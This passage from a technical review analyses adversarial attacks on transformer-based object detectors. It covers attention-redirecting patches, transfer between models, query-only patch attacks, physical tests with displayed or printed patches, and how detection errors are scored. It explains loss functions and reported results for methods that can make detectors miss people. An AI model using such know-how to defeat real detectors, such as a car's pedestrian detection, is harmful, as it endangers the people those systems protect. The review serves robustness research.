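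This is close to the test that is missing for whole-image attacks, but the encoder computes a query, a key and a value from each cell, so the replacement removes both the key that attracts attention and the harmful value. A researcher could separate their effects by restoring only the clean key and keeping the attacked value. Captured attention is still the most likely cause, because a single token among around 1,000 normally contributes little to the features of distant objects, and the ordinary patch could also use any harmful value it was able to produce.

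#### How much depends on the optimisation

In tests on image classifiers, adding an attention objective didn't always strengthen the attack. ViT-B-384 had a clean accuracy of 86.4 per cent on the sample of 1,000 images. An ordinary 16×16 patch, which covers 0.17 per cent of the input, cut this to 13.2 per cent, and adding the attention term cut it to 2.5 per cent. On DeiT-B, however, adding the term weakened the attack slightly, raising accuracy from 16.8 to 19.3 per cent.

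The attention term also depends on rescaling the queries and keys in each head. Without rescaling, the combined attack left ViT-B with an accuracy of 81.6 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. An attempt to capture attention can therefore fail because its objective is poorly scaled, even when the model is vulnerable.

### Redirecting the sampling points of deformable attention

In deformable attention, a query reads only a few sampling points, so no single key can capture all the queries. Alam, Tarchoun and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Deficit*, the published version of their study of deformable transformers, instead use a patch to move the sampling points. Their main objective is

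$$L_{\text{in}}=\sum_{l,h}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q,d,k}\left(p_q+\Delta p_{lhqdk}-T_k\right)^2$$

where $p_q+\Delta p_{lhqdk}$ is the position of sampling point $k$ for query $q$, in layer $l$, head $h$ and feature map $d$. $T_k$ is the place where the attacker wants that point to go, and $N$ is a normalising constant. If there are fewer target locations than sampling points, several points share a target.

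Alam and colleagues built four attacks from this objective:

- **Inward.** A source patch minimises $L_{\text{in}}$, which pulls the sampling points towards a target location.
- **Outward.** A source patch maximises $L_{\text{in}}$, which pushes the points away from the target location.
- **Standalone.** One patch pulls the points to itself and also raises the detection error.
- **Collaborative.** A source patch pulls the points towards a separate target patch, whose pixels raise the detection error.

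In a collaborative attack, the source patch changes where queries attend, and the target patch supplies harmful features there. A standalone patch must do both with the same pixels, and the gradients for the two tasks can conflict. Alam and colleagues handle this with PCGrad, a method that removes the conflicting part of each gradient. PCGrad speeds up the optimisation, but the attacks also work without it.

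The extra term that raises the points' logits probably matters less than moving the points, because it rewards an increase in every logit equally, and raising them all together can leave the attention weights unchanged. If all the points have reached the target, it also makes little difference which has the most weight.

#### Results on Deformable DETR

Alam and colleagues optimised their patches on 360 COCO images and tested them on 40 others, which is harder than fitting a new patch to each image. They resized the images to 768×768 pixels and used patches between 12 and 48 pixels wide, so even the largest covered less than 0.4 per cent of an image. The standalone and collaborative attacks lowered average precision to 0 with small patches, while the inward and outward attacks needed larger ones.

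The supplement to *Adversarial Attention Deficit* includes a table of scores for patches placed at even intervals or at random. The scale runs from 0 to 100, and the clean score is about 50.

| Attack | Uses the detection loss | Evenly spaced | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inward | No | 5.5 | 22.1 |
| Outward | No | 3.2 | 12.7 |
| Standalone | Yes | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Collaborative | Yes | 0.1 | 0.3 |

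The baseline attack, based mainly on Attention-Fool, left 40.5 with even spacing and 49.0 with random placement. Even spacing helps because it keeps every part of the image close to a patch. Jayasundara and colleagues describe the source patch as redirecting the sampling points of nearby tokens. Adding more source patches also made the attacks stronger.

The outward attack did better than the inward one with both placements. Moving the sampling points off the objects may therefore be enough, without sending them to a particular place. But this evidence has the same weakness as that from the whole-image attacks on DINO. A patch can only move the points by changing token features, which could harm detection directly.

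The detection loss could also explain much of the success of the standalone and collaborative attacks. A patch that maximised only the detection loss would show how much redirecting the sampling points adds, but the published comparisons don't include one. The inward and outward attacks show that the steering objective alone can do serious damage, but not that it works better than an ordinary patch.

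The 40 test images contain roughly 300 objects if they are typical of COCO. That is enough to show that detection collapsed, but too few to rank attacks that leave accuracy at 0.1 and 0.4. Alam and colleagues also stopped the optimisation early if accuracy under attack reached zero. If they measured that accuracy on the same 40 images, the result of exactly 0 slightly overstates the attack's effect, but this is unlikely to explain a drop of 50 points.

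The failure of the dense-attention baseline should be interpreted more cautiously. Alam and colleagues built the baseline from elements of Attention-Fool and Patch-Fool, neither of which was designed for deformable attention, so a better adaptation might do more damage. Another of their control experiments was clearly too weak. In the supplement to *Adversarial Attention Deficit*, whole-image noise with a limit of 32/255 left Deformable DETR's score at 50.0. That limit corresponds to only about 7 levels out of 255 if they applied it after standardising the pixel values, but AFOG, with a limit of 8 levels, cut the same type of detector from 44.5 to 4.8. The case against the dense-attention attack therefore depends more on the structure of deformable attention than on the measured score.

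#### Patches across several cameras

Alam and colleagues also attacked MVDeTr, a pedestrian detector that combines seven camera views on a shared map of the ground. Its deformable attention can place sampling points in any view, so a patch in one camera's view can affect what the detector samples from another. They measured its performance by multi-object detection accuracy (MODA), which subtracts the rates of missed people and false alarms from 100.

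The dense-attention baseline left a score of about 88 with patches in three views. The collaborative attack left 37.5 with target patches in four views and source patches in the other three, and 25.0 with source patches in four and target patches in the other three. The score fell to 0 with patches of both types in all seven views.

Spreading the patches over more cameras made the attack stronger even when the total number of altered pixels stayed the same. Under the collaborative attack, the score was 63.7 when one camera contained all the altered pixels, 24.1 with three cameras and 0 with seven. Extra camera views therefore don't guarantee protection if corrupted features from one view can influence the others. However, a target patch can also damage its own view directly, and the tests don't separate this damage from the effect of redirected attention.

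### Localising the attack on the object

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce LQA in *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors*. The attack puts a patch on each object and targets only the tokens inside that object's box, instead of trying to influence the whole image. They argue that background and object tokens differ too much for one patch to attract both. Tokens from a single object are more alike, and in their visualizations of DETR's attention, a patch most influences the tokens around it.

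The encoder part of the attack minimises

$$L_{\text{En}}=-\sum_{j}\sum_{i}a\left(x_j^{\text{adv}},x_i^{\text{obj}}\right)$$

where $x_j^{\text{adv}}$ is a token under the patch, $x_i^{\text{obj}}$ is a token in the object's box, and $a$ is the attention score between them. Minimising the negative sum raises these scores.

Wang and colleagues define $a(x_i,x_j)$ as the query of the first token multiplied by the key of the second, so their loss, taken literally, makes the patch tokens attend more to the object. But they intend to redirect the model's focus towards the patch, which requires the object's queries to attend to the patch's keys. The order of the tokens in the formula could be a notation error, or the attack could work partly by changing what information the patch tokens take in.

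The ratio of the average increase in attention on object tokens to the average increase on background tokens measures how local the effect is. It is 4.8 for LQA and 1.3 for Patch-Fool, which targets the whole image. This confirms that LQA's optimisation concentrates on objects, as its loss requires, but doesn't show that the extra attention makes the detections disappear.

#### The joint attention matrix

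LQA also targets cross-attention in the decoder. The decoder adds the cross-attention output to each object query's previous vector, called the residual. Wang and colleagues found that in DETR, this sum resembles the residual more closely in later decoder layers. They infer that a patch, which acts through the encoder's output, has less influence in those layers.

To measure the share of each source, they split the cross-attention output for object query $n$ into one contribution from each encoder token $m$:

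$$c_{nm}=\sum_h W_O^h\,a_{nm}^h\,W_V^h\,e_m$$

Here $e_m$ is the encoder token, $a_{nm}^h$ is the query's attention to it in head $h$, and the two matrices convert the token into its contribution to the output. The joint attention matrix $J$ lists these contributions for every object query, with the residual as the last entry. Its entries are divided by the sum of their absolute values, so that each is a share of the total.

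The attack minimises the decoder loss, which is the logarithm of the residual's total share over all object queries. Wang and colleagues considered raising the patch's share directly. They rejected this because each object query tends to cover its own region of the image, so it is hard to work out which query should respond to which patch token.

This indirect approach has limits. Suppose that the residual supplies 60 per cent of a query's output, the patch 4 per cent and the rest of the image 36 per cent. If the attack cuts the residual's share to 20 per cent and the other shares grow in proportion, the patch's share doubles to 8 per cent, but the share of the rest of the image also doubles, to 72 per cent. The loss makes the output depend more on the image as a whole, without favouring the patch over the other tokens.

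The decoder loss may still help when combined with the encoder loss. If the encoder has already mixed the patch's information into the object tokens, the decoder will take in more of it when the residual has less weight. In the tests on other detectors, the encoder loss produced most of the improvement and the decoder loss a smaller part.

The complete attack adds a term that favours the background label and another that keeps the patch smooth, which should make the patch more robust to noise in real scenes. During optimisation, LQA adjusts the weights of the encoder, decoder and label terms according to how each term has recently changed.

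Wang and colleagues optimised the patch on DETR with 614 images from INRIA Person, a pedestrian dataset. They report detection scores only for five other detectors, so LQA has no white-box score on DETR to compare with Attention-Fool's. Their closest thing to a direct test of the mechanism is the ratio of object to background attention, which doesn't measure detection.

### What the attacker must know and where the patch must lie

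Each attack needs full access to a model while the attacker optimises the patch, but they differ in what else they need.

| Attack | Attention it targets | Information besides the model's weights | Patch position in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-Fool | Dense | Position of the patch, to choose the key | One fixed spot near a corner |
| Inward and outward | Deformable | Target locations | Even or random spacing |
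| Standalone and collaborative | Deformable | Target locations, true labels and training loss | Even or random spacing |
| LQA | Dense, when optimising the patch | Object boxes | On each person |

Attention-Fool's attention-only version needs neither labels nor the detector's loss. However, the attacker must know in advance which token will lie under the patch, and the patch may fall on a different token if the camera moves. Lovisotto and colleagues tested only one position on DETR. On image classifiers, they moved the patch from the corner to the centre and re-optimised it, and most of the transformers stayed about as vulnerable. This suggests that the choice of position isn't critical, but because the patch was re-optimised, it doesn't show whether a finished patch would still work after being moved.

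Alam and colleagues tried to make one source patch work in several positions. They combined the gradients from all the positions, by averaging them or using only the largest, and the collaborative attack still reduced the score to 0.2 or less out of 100. They suggest printing such a patch on a T-shirt and the target patch on a bag or tent, but in these experiments they inserted the patches digitally.

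LQA requires the attacker to put a patch on every person to be hidden, so hiding a crowd would take many patches, whereas Attention-Fool's single patch can suppress detections across the scene. But LQA doesn't depend on attention reaching across the whole image, which makes it a more plausible attack on detectors that restrict which parts of the image each query can attend to. During optimisation, the patch appears at random positions in the person's box. In the digital tests, it sits at the centre, and its size is 0.13 times the height of the box. In a box 320 pixels tall and 160 pixels wide, the patch would be about 42 pixels wide and cover around 3 per cent of the area.

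## Tests on unseen models and in the physical world

An outsider who wants to fool the detector in a car or a security camera rarely has the model weights that a white-box attack needs. The attacker can instead transfer an attack from a substitute model, or send images to the target detector and adjust them based on its outputs. In a physical scene, the attacker also cannot control the exact pixels the detector receives, because they depend on the camera, the light and the viewing angle.

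### The transfer rate

Nazeri and colleagues measure transfer by comparing how much the same attacked images hurt two models:

$$TR=\frac{C_v-A_v}{C_s-A_s}$$

Here $C_s$ and $A_s$ are the source model's average precision on clean and attacked images, and $C_v$ and $A_v$ are the victim's scores on the same images. The attacker computed the perturbation on the source model. At a rate of 100 per cent, the victim loses as many points as the source.

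For example, PGD lowers DETR-R50's score on COCO from 0.420 to 0.095, a loss of 0.325. The transfer rate to Faster R-CNN, a convolutional detector, is 54.8 per cent, so Faster R-CNN loses 0.548 × 0.325, or about 0.178. The table shows the results of this calculation for all four attacks on DETR-R50, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Attack | Loss on DETR-R50 | Transfer rate | Loss on Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
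| FGSM, step 0.05 | 12.7 | 66.9% | 8.5 |
| PGD, step 0.03 | 32.5 | 54.8% | 17.8 |
| C&W, $c=3$ | 31.5 | 66.7% | 21.0 |
| Decoder-loss attack | 33.6 | 43.5% | 14.6 |

Nazeri and colleagues conclude that FGSM transfers best to Faster R-CNN, perhaps because a single step relies less on gradients specific to DETR. FGSM has the highest transfer rate in the table but does the least damage to Faster R-CNN. Its rate is high because the denominator, the damage to DETR-R50, is also small. An attacker would prefer C&W, which lowers Faster R-CNN's score by more than twice as many points.

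The rate also does not account for the victim's score on clean images. On the KITTI street scenes, FGSM transfers from DETR-R50-DC5 to Faster R-CNN at 105.9 per cent, but Faster R-CNN only drops about 18.6 points, from 55.3 to 36.7. That is still higher than the 35.2 that DETR-R50-DC5 scores on clean images.

A shared backbone seems to make little difference to this transfer. Faster R-CNN uses a ResNet-50 backbone here, as DETR-R50 does, while DETR-R101-DC5 uses a different one. On COCO, PGD transfers to Faster R-CNN at 54.8 per cent from DETR-R50 and at 51.0 per cent from DETR-R101-DC5. With FGSM, DETR-R101-DC5 is the slightly better source.

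### Transfer between detection transformers

PGD transfers almost perfectly within the DETR family, with transfer rates between 94 and 109 per cent across all pairs of the four models on COCO. The attack computed on DETR-R50 lowers the score of DETR-R101-DC5 by about 35.5 points, to 9.4. PGD computed directly on DETR-R101-DC5 lowers it to 9.0, so access to the target model's weights gives the attacker almost no advantage for this pair.

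A rate can exceed 100 per cent because the victim starts with a higher score, even if the attack works no better on it. DETR-R101-DC5 starts at 44.9 and DETR-R50 at 42.0, so an attack that brought both to zero would have a rate of 107 per cent.

The other attacks transfer less evenly. FGSM's rates within the family range from 65 to 108 per cent and C&W's from 56 to 99 per cent. C&W looks for the smallest change that fools the source model, which may leave too little margin to fool a slightly different one.

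These four models share the same overall design and training data. The KITTI versions also share their data, because Nazeri and colleagues retrained them all on the same images. The results therefore apply best to an attacker who knows roughly which public model the victim is based on. They don't show what happens if the victim's owner trained it on private photographs.

Jayasundara and colleagues tested transfer across a larger difference in architecture, between DETR-R50, whose encoder uses dense attention, and DINO-R50, whose encoder uses deformable attention. They compared their attention-corruption attack, using the dispersion target, with AFOG, which is guided by the detection error. The table also gives the transfer rate, calculated from their scores.

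| Source → victim | Attack | mAP of source | mAP of victim | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR → DINO | AFOG | 4.1 | 17.81 | 83% |
| DETR → DINO | Attention corruption | 0.97 | 12.19 | 90% |
| DINO → DETR | AFOG | 5.3 | 13.20 | 66% |
| DINO → DETR | Attention corruption | 4.18 | 12.35 | 66% |

On clean images, DETR-R50 scores 42.1 mAP and DINO-R50 scores 49.2, so each of these attacks removes well over half of the victim's mAP. The attention attack is clearly the strongest when transferred from DETR to DINO. From DINO to DETR, it leads by less than a point, and the transfer rates are practically equal.

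The attack is optimized to flatten DETR's query-key logits, which have no counterpart in DINO's encoder, yet it transfers to DINO. The perturbation must therefore do something more general than corrupt DETR's attention scores, and it probably damages the image features. Both detectors have a ResNet-50 backbone, and developers usually start such backbones from weights trained on ImageNet, so the two may share weaknesses there. Attention may still play a role in DINO's errors, because damaged features could distort DINO's own attention.

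A test on DINO with a Swin-L backbone would help to separate these explanations, but Jayasundara and colleagues report only this one pair. They list older transfer attacks, such as GHFD, that left most of that model's mAP intact. Those attacks use different substitute models, so their results are weak evidence of how well the attention attack would work.

### Attention-targeting patches on unseen detectors

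Wang and colleagues ran the broadest transfer test of an attack aimed at attention. They optimised the patch for their Localized Query Attack (LQA) on DETR, then tested it on five other detection transformers by placing it on people in images. Anchor-DETR, DAB-DETR and Conditional-DETR are variants of DETR that change its attention or its object queries. The test used 288 images from INRIA Person and 1,695 COCO images that contain people.

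The table shows the average precision for people at an overlap threshold of 0.5, calculated by subtracting the reported drops from the clean scores.

| Detector | INRIA, clean | INRIA, patch | COCO, clean | COCO, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor-DETR | 80.9 | 16.5 | 63.6 | 15.7 |
| DAB-DETR | 79.8 | 19.4 | 64.8 | 21.5 |
| Conditional-DETR | 75.0 | 6.5 | 51.1 | 15.0 |
| Deformable DETR | 81.2 | 24.6 | 65.6 | 27.7 |
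| DINO | 85.0 | 46.5 | 64.9 | 34.1 |

The patch lowers every detector's score, but DINO keeps more than half of its score in both tests. Deformable attention could be one reason, since Deformable DETR also keeps more of its score than most of the others. But DINO is the only one of the five with a Swin backbone instead of ResNet-50, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of attention and backbone.

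A simpler patch, optimised on DETR solely to make the background label more likely, lowers the five detectors' scores on INRIA by an average of 30.1 points, compared with 57.7 for LQA. Adding only LQA's encoder term to the simpler patch's objective increases the drop to 52.0 points, while adding only the decoder term increases it to 34.4. This is good evidence that an attention objective can help a patch transfer, although the scores don't show that the patch captures attention in the unseen models.

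LQA's advantage depends heavily on how it balances its objectives. With equal weights instead of adaptive ones, the average loss is only 38.4 points, slightly less than the 39.3 for the best rival, GNS, which rescales gradients to avoid overfitting to the source model. Using LQA's encoder term without its decoder term also causes a larger loss than weighting the objectives equally.

On COCO, Wang and colleagues give an average loss of 33.8 points for LQA, but the five values in their table average 39.2. LQA's lead over GNS is therefore 10.4 points, not the 5.0 they report.

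### Open-vocabulary and newer detectors

Some newer detectors accept a written description of what to find instead of choosing from a fixed list of categories. Nguyen and colleagues included two of these open-vocabulary detectors, GLIP and Grounding DINO, in a transfer test on 26 detectors. They again used EBAD with a limit of 10/255, but with several substitute models. They made one set of images with two convolutional substitutes and another with four.

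The table shows what percentage of its clean score each detector lost to the attack and, for comparison, to random noise of the same size. None of these five detectors was among the substitutes.

| Detector | Random noise | Two substitutes | Four substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, R101 | 5.3 | 15.1 | 23.3 |
| DETR-R50 | 5.5 | 16.6 | 25.5 |
| GLIP, Swin-L | 1.9 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-T | 2.9 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
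| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |

DETR lost slightly more than an unseen Faster R-CNN, although all the substitutes were convolutional. This result doesn't fit the common view that attacks on convolutional detectors transfer poorly to detection transformers. But the loss depends heavily on the substitutes. When Nguyen and colleagues used one substitute at a time on a sample of 500 images, DETR lost between 7 and 9 per cent, not much more than it loses to random noise.

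Grounding DINO and GLIP lost far less than DETR. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that newer designs and larger training sets may make such models more robust. The substitute models used to create the attacks may also have been too different from them. Using YOLOv3 and a GLIP model as substitutes instead didn't strengthen the attack much, and Grounding DINO with Swin-T lost 8.0 per cent. But none of these attacks used Grounding DINO's own gradients, so the small losses don't show how it would cope with a determined attacker.

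Scores fell by the largest percentage on small objects. With four substitute models, Grounding DINO with Swin-B lost 14.2 per cent of its score on small objects and 3.5 per cent on large ones. DETR lost 33.2 and 26.9 per cent. Detectors usually score lower on small objects even without an attack, so the same loss in points is a larger percentage there. This exaggerates the contrast, but transferred perturbations do seem to be less effective at hiding large objects, at least in relative terms.

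#### SAM 3

In *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026) report a much stronger result on SAM 3, a 2025 model that finds every object matching a short phrase, draws a box around each and marks its exact pixels. They optimised a single perturbation for all images and phrases, using only 100 images, full access to the model and the usual limit of 8/255. They then tested it on samples from five other datasets.

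The average score for boxes fell from 60.4 to 17.8, and the score for marked pixels fell from 59.4 to 18.7. A fixed perturbation is more practical than one computed for each image, because an attacker with access to the digital feed can add it to live video.

SAM 3 has a feature that might seem an ideal target. It calculates the score of candidate $i$ as

$$s_i=\sigma(\ell_i)\,\sigma(p)$$

where $\sigma(\ell_i)$ is the probability that the candidate matches the phrase and $\sigma(p)$ is the probability that the phrase applies to anything in the image. If the two are 0.9 and 0.95, the score is 0.86 and the candidate passes the threshold of 0.5. If the attacker lowers the second to 0.5, the score drops to 0.45, and every other candidate for that phrase falls in the same proportion.

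Yet when Wang, Zhang and Yang limited the score part of their objective to this shared factor, the pixel score stayed at 57.3. Targeting the individual candidates lowered it to 37.5, and targeting the product of both lowered it to 18.7. The part of the full objective that pushes the image features away from their clean values contributed most. The attack shows that an open-vocabulary model can fail badly, but because no part of the objective targets attention, it does not show that attention causes the failure.

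The budget also matters more than in attacks tailored to one image. The pixel score was 56.7 at 4/255 and 5.8 at 16/255. The attention attack on DETR-R50, which is tailored to a single image, was already strong at 2/255.

Wang, Zhang and Yang then applied the same perturbation to SAM 3.1, an updated model, without using its gradients. Its pixel score fell from 45.8 to 13.7. Both models kept about 30 per cent of their clean scores, but the transfer rate under Nazeri and colleagues' formula is only 79 per cent because SAM 3.1 had a lower clean score in these tests.

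An attack can also cause errors on later, unaltered video frames, because SAM 3 carries information forward from earlier frames. In 15-frame clips, altering only the first frame lowered SAM 3's box score on the remaining frames by 5.3 points. Altering the first 14 frames lowered the score on the last frame by 11.2 points.

*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a second attack on SAM 3, with examples where the user indicates the object by a point, a box or a phrase.

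*Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) describes a different kind of attack on Grounding DINO. The attacker is a contractor who adapts the model to a customer's images and secretly trains it to respond to a visual trigger. The model then mislabels or fails to detect objects with the trigger. This attack requires control over training, so it provides little evidence about whether a perturbation made on one model will work on another.

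None of these transfer experiments tested RT-DETR, RF-DETR or Co-DETR, three other recent detection transformers. The results for DINO are the closest evidence in these studies, but detectors differ so much that it is risky to assume these three would behave the same way.

### Attacks that only query the detector

An attacker without a good substitute model can refine an attack using the target detector's outputs. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that uses only the detector's boxes, labels and confidence scores. It tries many versions of a patch and keeps the changes that lower the confidence of the most confident class in the image. An attack counts as successful if that confidence falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or below.

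The attack succeeded on 59.1 per cent of images with YOLOS, a transformer detector, compared with 77.5 per cent for YOLOv5 and 89.7 per cent for Faster R-CNN, both convolutional. On YOLOS it needed a median of 290 queries and a patch covering 8.3 per cent of the image. That share is about 20 times that of the 64×64 patch in the earlier example photograph, but here the attacker had no access to the model's gradients.

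The three detectors aren't enough to show that transformers resist such attacks better, and some of the supporting figures are inconsistent. For YOLOv5, one table gives a median of 1,079 queries and another gives 49 for the same attack. For Faster R-CNN, the reported confidence drop of 0.075 is hard to reconcile with the 89.7 per cent success rate, because each success requires a drop of at least 0.25. The measure also covers only one class per image, so the detector may still find most of the objects in a scene after a successful attack.

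A few hundred queries is a small number. Nguyen and colleagues note that some earlier attacks used between 5,000 and 100,000, which a system's operator could easily notice. But even an attack with 290 queries needs a detector that returns its confidence scores. An online service might return them, whereas a pedestrian can't normally see the scores from a car's detector.

### Tests in physical scenes

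*Adversarial Patch and Camouflage Attacks on Aerial Object Detection* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) says that printing, lighting and rephotographing a scene largely destroys whole-image perturbations, so they are poorly suited to physical attacks. Patches are more likely to work, because the attacker can make large changes to a patch's pixels and optimise the patch to survive changes in size, angle and brightness.

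Wang and colleagues tested LQA in a real scene by displaying the patch on a tablet and filming it with a Xiaomi 14 Pro phone. They ran Anchor-DETR and Deformable DETR on the video and counted only detections with a confidence above 0.7. Their published pictures show the results at 1, 4, 9 and 12 seconds.

Wang and colleagues don't report the number of trials, the distances and angles, or a success rate. The test therefore shows that the patch can affect these detectors through a camera, but not how reliably. The confidence threshold also affects what counts as success, because a person whose confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.65 disappears from the results even though the detector still finds them. Showing the patch on a bright screen avoids the colour errors of printing, so a paper patch might do worse. Wang and colleagues found that lighting, viewing angle and the material used to display the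 patch strongly affected the outcome.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues describe their conditions more fully, but they tested their printed patch only on YOLOv5. They put it on a bottle and photographed four combinations of distance, angle and bottle:

| Distance | Angle | Bottle | YOLOv5's top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 0° | Original | Chair, 0.59 |
| 50 cm | 10° | Original | TV monitor, 0.35 |
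| 54 cm | 0° | New bottle 1 | Bottle, 0.41, wrong box |
| 54 cm | 0° | New bottle 2 | Bottle, 0.81, wrong box |

Without the patch, YOLOv5 recognised the bottle with a confidence above 0.90. So the patch caused an error each time, but it changed the label only on the original bottle. The four photographs, all taken from close range and nearly straight on, do not establish a success rate for ordinary use. They also provide no evidence about transformers, because the physical test did not include YOLOS.

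This gap extends to the wider literature on physical attacks. Shrestha and colleagues reviewed 107 papers, published up to July 2026, on patches and camouflage relevant to detection from drones and satellites. YOLO models were by far the most common targets, and only a few studies tested transformer-based detectors. They also found that most studies treat a change of viewpoint as a change in the object's size. But an oblique view also shows different surfaces and distorts the patch, so tests that only resize the patch can overstate how well it would work.

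In the experiments on detection transformers described here, the researchers ran all the models themselves, and none attacked a product in service. A car may combine several frames and sensors before it acts, so a missed object in one video frame need not lead to a wrong decision. But a brief failure at the wrong moment could matter even if the detector's average score stays high. To measure that risk, researchers would need to test the complete system repeatedly, recording how long each object goes undetected and how the system responds.

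## What failed detections and attention maps show

Some detection errors are more dangerous than others. A car that misses a pedestrian may hit them, while one that detects a pedestrian who isn't there may brake for no reason. Mean average precision (mAP) counts both as errors, and most attack studies report little else. They show the kinds of error and the attention behind them mainly through a few example pictures.

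### Four failures with the same score

Bolya and colleagues sort detection errors into six types: a wrong label, a misplaced box, both at once, a duplicate, a box around background and a missed object. *Are All Marine Species Created Equal?* (2025), a study of underwater detection, points out that a single mistake can count twice. If the detector labels a dog as a cat, the predicted cat is a false positive and the unmatched dog is a false negative.

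Suppose that some test images contain ten pedestrians and the detector finds all of them with perfect boxes. Its average precision for "person" is 100. Four quite different attacks could each cut that to about 50:

| Failure | Output under attack | Why the score is about 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | Five pedestrians disappear | Recall stops at one half |
| Mislabelled | Five pedestrians become bicycles | Recall for "person" stops at one half |
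| Misplaced | All ten boxes shift to an IoU of 0.72 | The boxes pass five of the ten overlap thresholds |
| Invented | Ten false pedestrians outrank the real ones | Precision only reaches one half |

In the last case, COCO's evaluation takes the highest precision at or beyond each level of recall, which is 10 correct detections out of 20, or 50%. If the ten false pedestrians had lower confidence than the real ones, the score would stay at 100.

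AFOG's vanishing and fabrication variants show the same ambiguity in practice. Both bring mAP below 10 on most detectors, although the vanishing variant is designed to remove detections and the fabrication variant to add false ones.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection*, argue that suppressing correct boxes often fails because a neighbouring box takes the place of the suppressed one, so they also try to increase false positives. Adding this goal to an older attack lowered mAP from 31 to 27 on one convolutional detector and from 31 to 28 on another.

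### Recall and error types under attack

Nazeri and colleagues report both average recall and average precision. Average recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds with the right label, averaged over the same ten overlap thresholds. The table shows their results for DETR-R50 on COCO and the ratio of the two scores.

| Attack | Average precision | Average recall | Precision ÷ recall |
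|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0 | 57.4 | 0.73 |
| FGSM, step 0.05 | 29.3 | 45.9 | 0.64 |
| PGD, step 0.03 | 9.5 | 20.9 | 0.45 |
| C&W, $c=5$ | 8.7 | 20.9 | 0.42 |
| Decoder-loss attack | 8.4 | 20.3 | 0.41 |

The two scores would be nearly equal if the detector ranked every object it found above every false detection, so their ratio shows roughly how consistently it does this. PGD removes almost two thirds of the recall and lowers the ratio from 0.73 to 0.45. Under attack, then, DETR finds fewer objects, and false detections more often outrank the ones it still finds.

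Recall doesn't show whether a lost object was missed, mislabelled or misplaced. It also counts some objects that a user would never see, because Carion and colleagues replace each "no object" output with the next most probable label during evaluation to get a higher score. A query that gives "no object" a probability of 97 per cent can still count as finding a cyclist if "cyclist" is the next most probable label and the box is right. Both scores may therefore understate how many objects vanish from a system that ignores low-confidence detections. Nguyen and colleagues describe a more direct measure, the average number of objects per image detected above a chosen confidence, but it doesn't separate real objects from false detections.

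Changing the overlap threshold can help separate missed objects from misplaced boxes. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) does this for vision-language models, which can return boxes in response to a written prompt. If a model outputs no box, it fails at every threshold, so a stricter threshold hardly changes the attack's success rate. For Qwen3-VL-2B, which always outputs a box, the success rate rose from 20.1 per cent at a threshold of 0.5 to 95.6 per cent at 0.9.

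*On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) gives the most detailed breakdown of a detection transformer's errors under attack. It covers DN-DETR, a faster-training descendant of DETR, and two convolutional detectors. The analysis stops counting misplaced boxes as errors, then wrong labels, then boxes around background, and measures how much the score improves at each step. It attributes the remaining errors to missed objects. On all three detectors, an attack on the label loss mainly caused missed objects and false detections in the background.

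The size of each share depends partly on this order, because discounting one type of error can change how much the next one matters. Bolya and colleagues' tool, TIDE, avoids this by measuring each type separately, but none of the attack studies on detection transformers described here uses it.

*What's in the Black Box?* (2022) sorts false negatives by the part of the detector that failed, which even a full count of missed objects would not show. In DETR, a researcher could inspect all 100 raw outputs for each missed person. If an output has a good box around the person but the label "no object", the classification failed. If no output has a box near the person, the detector also failed to locate the person.

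### Object size

When DETR enlarges a 480 × 640 photograph so that its shorter side is 800 pixels, an object of 32 × 32 original pixels covers fewer than three tokens. An object of 96 × 96 pixels, COCO's threshold for "large", covers about 25, and one of 300 × 400 pixels covers about 325. The "large" category therefore includes both a medium-sized dog in the background and a person who fills much of the picture.

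More tokens could protect an object because if the attack corrupts some of them, the decoder can still use the rest. *Category-wise Attack* (2020) suggests a similar explanation for why small objects were more vulnerable on CenterNet, a convolutional detector. Larger objects have more key points, and the attack has to suppress all of them.

But a larger object also gives the attacker more pixel values to change. A whole-image attack can change 360,000 inside the 300 × 400 object and only about 3,000 inside the 32 × 32 one. The attention attack by Jayasundara and colleagues may even favour large objects, because its loss averages over all object tokens in the image. With both objects in one picture, the larger one would account for more than 99 per cent of those tokens.

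When an attack shifts boxes by the same distance, scoring favours large objects. A sideways shift of 10 pixels lowers the IoU to 0.52 for an object 32 pixels wide, 0.81 for one 96 pixels wide and 0.94 for one 300 pixels wide. Of COCO's ten IoU thresholds, the 32-pixel object then passes only one, the 96-pixel object seven and the 300-pixel object nine.

Li and colleagues report DN-DETR's average precision by object size under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 4/255. They tested an ordinary model and one trained on attacked images, a defence called adversarial training.

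| Training and attack | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no attack | 19.4 | 45.6 | 62.0 |
| Ordinary, label loss | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial, no attack | 12.5 | 34.1 | 49.6 |
| Adversarial, label loss | 5.3 | 17.7 | 26.7 |
| Adversarial, box loss | 8.2 | 25.7 | 41.9 |

In the ordinary model, the attack wipes out detections of objects of every size. Under the attack on the label loss, the adversarially trained model keeps 42 per cent of its score on small objects, 52 per cent on medium ones and 54 per cent on large ones. The score on large objects still falls by the most points, 22.9 compared with 7.2 for small ones. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness at each size depends on how well the detector detects objects of that size in clean images.

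The attack on the box loss leaves 66, 75 and 84 per cent, so object size matters more for this attack. This fits the calculation above, in which the same shift harms a small box more than a large one.

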